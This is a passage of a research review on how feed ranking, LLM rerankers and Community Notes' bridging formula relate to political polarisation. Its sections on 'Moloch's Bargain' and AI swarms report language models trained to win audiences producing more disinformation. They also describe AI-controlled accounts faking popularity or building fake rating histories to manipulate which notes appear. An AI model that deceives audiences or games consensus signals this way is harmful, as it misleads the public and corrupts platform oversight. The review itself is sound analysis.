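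That prediction is hard to believe, because someone who replies in fury is unlikely to have been persuaded. The model also leaves out how users feel about the people who wrote the posts. It can therefore describe how opinions might diverge, but it is of little use for explaining the out-group hostility that most of the feed experiments were designed to measure.

### A loop that runs through other readers

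In that model, each person interacts only with the system. When a system ranks by popularity, what one reader clicks also changes what the next one sees. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of ranking with human readers in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Two of the team, Germano and Gómez, had earlier described the feedback loop between clicks and rankings in an economic model.

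The researchers recruited 1,534 people in the United States. Each person saw lists of ten news articles about the same event, with each article labelled by political leaning. They clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. Some lists were common to everyone and ranked articles by clicks alone. Others were separate for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers, and in these a like or share counted as much as 100 extra clicks.

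On the personalised lists, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often, mostly in place of centrist news. An earlier experiment with 432 people helps to explain why. About half of the participants with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had opened, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the others. The choices of people with extreme views therefore had more influence on the ranking and moved extreme articles up the list, where milder readers on the same side were more likely to click on them. Position had a modest effect. All else being equal, the top article in a list of ten was about twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one.

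The experiment measured this effect, but it tested a drastic change. It rewarded likes and shares far more steeply than X's published weights favour a reply over a like. It also introduced personalisation and the reward together, and only the team's simulations separate them. In those simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on the gap between what the left and the right read. Each combination of topic and ranking type had only three independent lists, too few for a significance test that treats each list as a single observation. The experiment measured clicks, and participants saw each topic only once, so it could not show whether anybody's opinions changed.

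### Which comes first, separation or disagreement?

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates users who can change whom they follow as well as what they think. The 500 users hold opinions between −1 and 1, and each starts by following about 15 others. Each user's opinion is influenced only by posts within 0.45 of it and moves towards the average of those posts. Users occasionally unfollow an account outside that range and instead follow one whose recommended post they find agreeable. They can also repost what they have read.

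Zhao and colleagues distinguish segregation, where people mostly follow others who think alike, from polarisation, where opinions across the population split into separate groups. If users change their minds quickly, opinions split before the ties between the groups break. If they change their minds slowly, they have time to change whom they follow, so the network forms clusters while opinions are still spread out.

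The effect can depend on the type of recommender. One type picks posts expressing opinions closest to the user's own, and another picks accounts that share many contacts with the user. When social influence and changes in users' ties were about equally strong, matching by opinion pushed the network towards segregation first. In some cases where influence was stronger, matching by opinion had the opposite effect.

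When networks segregate before opinions diverge, a survey of opinions could miss the early signs of division, but data on who follows whom would show them. Gauthier's experiment on X cannot show which came first, because both the accounts people followed and their views on policy had changed by the end.

Matching by opinion was not always harmful in the simulation, since it tended to prevent a temporary split in societies that ended in agreement. On the segregation-first path, a substantial share of societies ended up divided when users could repost, but nearly all reached consensus when they could not. The 2020 Facebook experiment on reshares found no such effect, but it removed reshares only for some users, while the simulation removed them for everyone from the start.

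These users also differ from real ones in an important way. They ignore people they disagree with and never come to dislike them.

### Simulated users who read the posts

In both of these models, a polite post and an insulting one with the same stance have the same effect. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) replaced the formulas with language models that write and read text. When they added one dismissive sentence to a post, readers who disagreed moved towards its author by an average of 0.06 instead of 0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1.

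Their main simulation has 100 users with an average of five contacts each. At each of 200 steps, one user writes a post about remote work, and a language model playing each recipient determines whether that recipient's opinion changes. The team ran it ten times without recommendation and ten times with each of four recommenders. Two recommenders added 200 permanent links between users before the start, and two showed every post to four extra people. Within each pair, one chose people based on shared contacts, and the other based on both shared contacts and similar opinions.

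Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, ended at 0.64 without recommendation. It ended 0.05 to 0.12 higher with each of the four recommenders, and every increase was statistically significant.

But users also read roughly 1.8 times as many posts over 200 steps with recommendation, because a post reached about nine people instead of about five. If reading posts polarises these simulated users whoever wrote them, any system that delivers more posts will appear polarising, however it selects them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore stopped each run with a recommender once it had delivered as many posts as the runs without one did in 200 steps, which took 113 steps on average.

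With exposure matched in this way, polarisation was between 0.68 and 0.72, an increase of 0.04 to 0.08. For the recommender with the largest effect, extra reading accounted for about a third of the original rise. The remaining differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The shorter runs also contained fewer posts, so the check did not hold everything else constant. The study did not include a recommender that chose the extra readers at random, which would have been a useful comparison.

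After being shown a post from the other side, the language models moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model. If real people do this less often, the simulation exaggerates how fast people polarise.

### What better prediction could change

A more capable system might predict users' behaviour more accurately, or it might interpret the content of posts. These abilities could have opposite effects on how much hostility people see.

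Suppose 100 hostile posts are available for a woman's feed, and ten of them insult the town where she lives. She has an 11 per cent chance of replying to each of those ten and a 1 per cent chance of replying to each of the others. A crude model that can't distinguish them predicts the average, 2 per cent, for all 100. If a reply counts as ten likes, as in X's August weights, the crude model's prediction is equivalent to 0.2 likes for each post. An accurate model's predictions are equivalent to 1.1 likes for each of the ten insults and 0.1 for each of the other posts.

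If harmless posts score 0.25, the crude model ranks all 100 hostile posts below them, while the accurate model ranks ten above them. If harmless posts score 0.15, the crude model ranks all 100 hostile posts above them, while the accurate model still ranks only ten above them. Better prediction can therefore raise or lower the number of hostile posts she sees, but the ones she sees are those most likely to provoke her. We don't know which case is more common on real platforms, because none of the audits ran an older and a newer ranker on the same posts.

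The nearest evidence comes from YouTube. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) took the viewing histories of 97 Americans and the 30 videos that YouTube recommended at each point. They asked three language models to reorder the videos to suit each history. Their analysis covered mainly right-leaning viewing. No viewer saw the new lists, so the study did not measure their effect on people.

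Ghasemian and colleagues report how often one kind of video ranks above another, with 50 per cent meaning no preference. Videos that shared the viewer's politics ranked above others 50 per cent of the time in YouTube's own order, and between 59 and 71 per cent of the time when language models ranked them. For conspiratorial or extreme videos, the figure rose from 48 per cent in YouTube's order to 61 and 62 per cent with two of the models.

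The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not significantly raise the share of extreme videos, although it also matched viewing histories better than YouTube did. It is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same company and was one of the two models that did raise the share. A much simpler method, which only measured how similar the videos' texts were, raised it to 68 per cent. Matching a person's history closely therefore seems to carry the risk, whether or not a language model does it, and greater capability does not necessarily make the risk worse.

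The ability to interpret content could also help reduce divisions. A system that learns only from clicks and replies cannot directly distinguish an insult from a joke if both attract the same response, but a language model can also use the words themselves. Piccardi's team used one to find the hostile posts that their extension moved down. When Ghasemian and colleagues added an instruction to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material, the figure for extreme videos fell to between 24 and 43 per cent. The lists lost most of their advantage over YouTube's in matching the viewer's history, but still matched it about as well or slightly better.

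Without such an instruction, a language model may favour divisive material. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly choose ten posts out of 100 from X, Bluesky or Reddit. When the prompt asked only for a ranking, the chosen posts scored on average 0.21 higher for polarisation than the pool, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the score is a rough guide to hostility and may partly reflect serious subjects, since the average Reddit post scored 0.82 and the models also favoured posts about news and social issues.

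The results for toxic language are easier to interpret. When Pagan and colleagues asked for posts that would get the most engagement, Anthropic's Claude chose ones that were 0.14 more toxic than the pool, also on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked for informative posts, its choices were 0.10 less toxic than the pool. Google's model changed by a similar amount and OpenAI's by less. The models had no information about individual users, and companies have since released newer ones, so the exact figures may not apply to any current feed. But the reversal shows that the goal a company sets can change whether a model favours more or less toxic posts. X's 2026 ranker learns from users' behaviour, so a more capable version would mainly predict that behaviour better.

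### Posts written to suit the ranker

Clementson's argument about supply assumed that human authors gradually learn what spreads. A company or campaign can now train a language model to do this in a single run. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write competing posts about news articles, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. They then trained each model on the winning posts.

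With the more effective training method, one model, Qwen, won 57.5 per cent of its contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The other model, Llama, won 52.4 per cent, and its disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. El and Zou's summary gives only Qwen's increase, as 188.6 per cent. In a separate test with election messages, both models became more populist as they won more votes. A language model simulated the voters and social media users, so these results describe what could happen if real audiences reward the same things.

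Evidence from actual platforms is less dramatic. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that Grok's posts on X got about 8 per cent fewer likes and 37.5 per cent fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations. Users generally know that Grok is a machine, though, and a disguised account might do better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on scams and propaganda made with its products, describes a single batch of posts whose views ranged from almost none to tens of thousands. The company concluded that AI-generated text was not in itself the decisive factor.

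### Accounts that feign popularity

Machine-run accounts can also supply the engagement. In the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to the responses they get. These accounts could like one another's posts to make a view seem widely held. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones the recommendation system promotes.

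How much false likes would boost content depends on the ranking formula. In D'Ignazi's experiment, the score added up other readers' actions, so a few dozen fake accounts could have put an article at the top. On X, false likes would help a post spread only if they changed the model's predictions for a viewer or got the post into the pool of candidates. They could still mislead anyone who takes the count as a sign of what most people think.

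Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the record so far gives reasons to be cautious about predicting them. They note that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. In another report, OpenAI describes an AI-assisted operation on X whose posts mostly drew little or no visible engagement. The operators in a third OpenAI report had studied how Facebook's recommendation system might help them reach new audiences, which shows that they hoped to use it but not that they succeeded.

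The largest measurement of coordinated accounts, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts that repeatedly posted the same texts, which is much cruder than what a swarm would do. It found them among posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classed as Japanese. The accounts published about 495 million such posts, overwhelmingly on subjects other than politics. In the large chains of reactions that the researchers could trace, most reactions came from the coordinated accounts themselves. X had suspended 97 per cent of the accounts by the time the researchers checked.

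That is little evidence of political influence, but Ichikawa and colleagues searched for repeated wording, which a competent swarm would avoid to escape detection. The study therefore cannot show how common such swarms are.

Schroeder and colleagues also forecast a side effect that could occur even if no one believed the fake accounts. If machine-written posts fill the feeds, ranking systems may rely more on follower numbers and verification badges as signs that an author is real. This would give celebrities, politicians and large news outlets more reach and ordinary users less.

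## Can feeds be designed to reduce division?

The same language model can pick more or fewer toxic posts, depending on the goal its operator sets, so a company could make reducing division a goal of its feed. The results would be evidence about all three views of social media, because a better ranking should help if ranking causes division, but do little if platforms have small effects or if connection itself divides people. Companies are unlikely to adopt such a design voluntarily if it loses them much engagement.

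### Bridging-based ranking

The best-developed proposal is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. Ovadya and Thorburn describe it as a subsidy that offsets the rewards for divisive behaviour, much as a government might subsidise clean cars to offset pollution.

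They consider the most promising signal to be diverse approval, which means approval from different groups rather than from a majority. People can approve of a post without agreeing with it. For example, a supporter of gun control might value a hunter's explanation of why he opposes it and still vote for gun control.

Simply showing people more posts by their opponents can backfire. An essay by peacebuilders and engineers, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites research showing that the quality of contact between groups matters more than the amount. Contact helps most when people meet as equals, share a goal and have reason to cooperate, but arguments in the replies to a stranger's post rarely satisfy those conditions.

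The essay aims to turn destructive conflict, in which people deny their opponents' dignity, into constructive conflict over issues. It recommends that platforms limit how widely one person can broadcast a message and, in sensitive situations, stop ranking posts by comments, shares or time spent. It describes deleting posts as less promising, because most divisive posts break no rule.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

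The largest working example of bridging is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers rate one another's fact-checks. It shows whether a platform can identify material that both sides value, and how much speed and coverage it loses by doing so, although Community Notes does not rank the feed.

The system began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, which recommended a note if at least 84 per cent of its raters found it helpful. A large enough faction could therefore push its own notes through. In February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at the company, describe in *Birdwatch*:

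predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The constant reflects how generous raters are in general, and leniency reflects how generous one rater is. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ. The system receives no data on anyone's politics. A program adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as well as possible, and people who judge the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. In the original version, Twitter showed a note if its quality was at least 0.40.

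Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten of −1. The constant is 0.2 and everyone's leniency is zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger side finds it helpful | 90 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Smaller side finds it helpful | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 70% |
| Result under the 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's quality | 0.3 | 0.5 |
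| Result under the bridging rule | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller side, which matches the ratings. Viewpoint accounts for much of note A's support, so its quality is only 0.3. For note B, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for both sides. Fewer people support note B, but their viewpoints do not explain their support, so the formula attributes that support to quality.

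If the ten people on the smaller side never rated note A, the ratings alone could not separate quality from viewpoint, because any two values that add up to 0.8 would predict the larger side's ratings perfectly. The program chooses among these pairs by penalising large values, five times as heavily for quality as for viewpoint. A quality of 0.13 and a viewpoint of 0.67 give the smallest total penalty, so the note stays hidden however many people on one side like it.

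Community Notes estimates how well a note matches each rater's viewpoint in order to discount that match. An ordinary recommendation system can use almost the same formula to show people whatever matches their viewpoint.

### What Community Notes has achieved

Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula by showing Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. Notes chosen by the formula made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule. The 41 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to pick the best of several formulas. The reduction was 26 per cent in a later survey, which also set a lower bar for including notes.

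Notes also reduce resharing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, cites one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced spread by 62 per cent on average.

The main weakness of notes is delay. *The trust consensus paradox*, a report by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites an average of 26 hours, and a half-life of about six hours for reposts. If reposting halves every six hours, 82 per cent of a post's reposts have happened after 15 hours and 95 per cent after 26. A note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46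 per cent would then reduce the total by only about 8 per cent if it appeared after 15 hours, and about 2 per cent if it appeared after 26. The calculation is rough, but it agrees with evidence cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues that notes come too late to reduce engagement much.

Writing notes faster removes only part of the delay, because notes then wait for a verdict. For health notes, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours from post to note, and about the same from note to verdict. In data from September 2025 to March 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI-written and human-written notes both waited a median of about six hours for a verdict, falling to about five hours by early 2026.

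*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.33 million Community Notes with at least five ratings each, using data from June 2026, and found that X had published only 10.85 per cent of them. X published a smaller share of notes on divisive subjects, with 6.7 per cent for immigration and 6.3 per cent for Israel and Gaza, compared with 27.2 per cent for scams.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that, in data from 2022 to 2024, 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared. After a note became visible, raters who usually agreed with its author added support and those who usually disagreed added negative ratings, which could end the agreement that had made it visible.

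AI writers have increased the number of notes X shows each day, which has grown by 86 per cent since X admitted them in September 2025, according to Miller and colleagues. X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of all displayed notes in June 2026 while using only 22 per cent of ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. People still decide which notes appear, but X's software now writes most of the notes they approve, so a consistent slant in the posts it chooses would affect the whole system. R Street Institute found that raters who marked an AI note unhelpful most often said the post had not needed a note.

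### Did bridging make contributors less divided?

Correcting false claims does not necessarily reduce division. The closest evidence on division comes from Bertani and colleagues, who compared contributors before and after the bridging formula replaced the 84 per cent rule. Contributors became less clearly split into two opposing groups, with a score for the split falling from 0.74 to 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect split. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent. People criticised one another's notes more often, though their criticism followed partisan lines less often.

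That pattern resembles the cross-cutting conflict that Törnberg considers healthy. It may have other causes, since the number of contributors was growing and there was no control group, but it also held among people who contributed in both periods. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra criticism arose partly because new contributors must earn the right to write notes by rating accurately, and spotting a flaw takes less work than checking every source.

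*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people whose misleading posts received a visible note with people whose similar posts had only notes that X never displayed. Public correction made no detectable difference to how often people later posted misleading content. If ranking does shape what people write, as Clementson argues, a late correction under an occasional post may be too weak to reverse that influence.

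### Bland posts, justified anger and minority views

A feed that rewards broad approval could fill up with cat videos, because almost everyone likes them. Ovadya and Thorburn raise this objection themselves. Consistent with it, typical words in the notes that bridge most easily include "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a term for handing out cryptocurrency). A designer can respond by comparing political posts only with other political posts. The Diverse Approval ranker tested by Stray and colleagues did this by requiring every replacement to concern a political or social issue. This keeps politics in the feed, but it could still favour the safest political posts.

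In 1960, few segregationists would have approved of a demand to end racial segregation in the American South, however politely it was worded. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that destructive conflict can drive social change and that reducing it could slow that change. They reply that bridging should change how people conduct a conflict without changing what the conflict is about. The Knight essay similarly rejects the suppression of all conflict as "authoritarian pacification".

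This reply is more accurate about the goal than about the formula. Under the Community Notes formula, a vicious post and a polite demand that one side hates can get the same ratings, and therefore the same quality score. A ranker that scores the wording of posts can distinguish them, but it may penalise a victim's outrage along with a bully's. Giving bridging a modest weight alongside other goals would limit both errors, because no post would need the other side's approval to appear.

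Bridging can also unite people against another group. Ovadya and Thorburn note that some people on the left and the right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, so a post expressing it could win approval from both sides. They accept that a platform may need additional limits on what it promotes. Some of those limits would still have to come from rules against hate speech.

People who fit neither camp may lose influence too. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters differ on left and right and, largely independently, on what seems to be trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. X's formula gives each person only one viewpoint score. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those least divisive on trust and 11.7 per cent of those most divisive on it.

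Adding a trust score would not by itself get those notes shown. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the notes scored low on quality in both versions of the formula, and some may be less helpful. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which would hide even more notes, or just one.

The original system also excluded many dissenters by discarding all the ratings of anyone whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66 per cent of the time. Together with a check on the quality of people's own notes, this removed about half of the raters. The filter protects the system from careless and malicious users, but it would also exclude a rater who is often right when most people are wrong.

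Fake accounts are a further risk. A swarm of AI-controlled accounts could spend months imitating conservative and liberal raters, then agree on a chosen note. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. Bridging is harder to manipulate than a majority vote because the accounts must first build convincing rating histories on both sides, but it also makes a fake consensus more persuasive if the manipulation succeeds.

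Ovadya and Thorburn's most general reply to these objections is that engagement-based ranking is not neutral either, and that companies adopted it without comparable scrutiny. That is a good reason to test bridging against the current feed rather than an ideal one, but it does not show that bridging would perform better.

### Why companies might not adopt it

Optimising more for bridging means optimising less for engagement, but platforms may lose little by it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, most of the new rankers slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Ovadya and Thorburn say bridging might also save money on moderation and keep users for longer, though they expect it to be hardest to sustain where platforms compete fiercely for attention.

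Users put little pressure on companies to change, because anyone who leaves a platform on their own loses touch with everyone who stays. Miller and colleagues report that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced systems similar to Community Notes. These systems add notes to occasional posts without changing how the feed is ranked, so their adoption is weak evidence that companies would accept bridging in the ranking itself.

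### Legal duties on ranking

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts some outside pressure on companies. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Bekavac and Mayer summarise, these platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and the law names the design of recommendation systems as a factor in those risks. Platforms must explain the main criteria for their recommendations in plain language and offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling, so it does not use a record of the person's behaviour or characteristics. The law also gives approved researchers their right to request non-public data and lets regulators demand an explanation of how a ranking system works.

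None of these duties obliges a company to use bridging. A chronological feed satisfies the rule on profiling, but switching people to one did not measurably reduce their dislike of opponents on Facebook, Instagram or X. The duty to reduce risks could require more, because a regulator could in principle find that a ranking formula harms civic discourse and that the company has done too little about it. To prove that, the regulator would need evidence that researchers have struggled to produce. The duty to share data may therefore turn out to be the most useful, since it would let outsiders compare rankings without relying on volunteers and browser extensions.

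In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over its paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern X's ranking. Bekavac and Mayer report that the Commission has since opened a formal investigation into the risks of deploying Grok in the EU. In January 2026 the Commission also extended an older investigation of X to cover the move to a Grok-based recommendation system.

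China regulates ranking more directly. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations and to promote "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches. A government with this power over platforms can also use it to hide its critics. The Knight essay proposes a different role for public authority, with openly agreed guidelines and published measures of conflict. Platforms would reward constructive behaviour on every side, without a company or government deciding which side is right.
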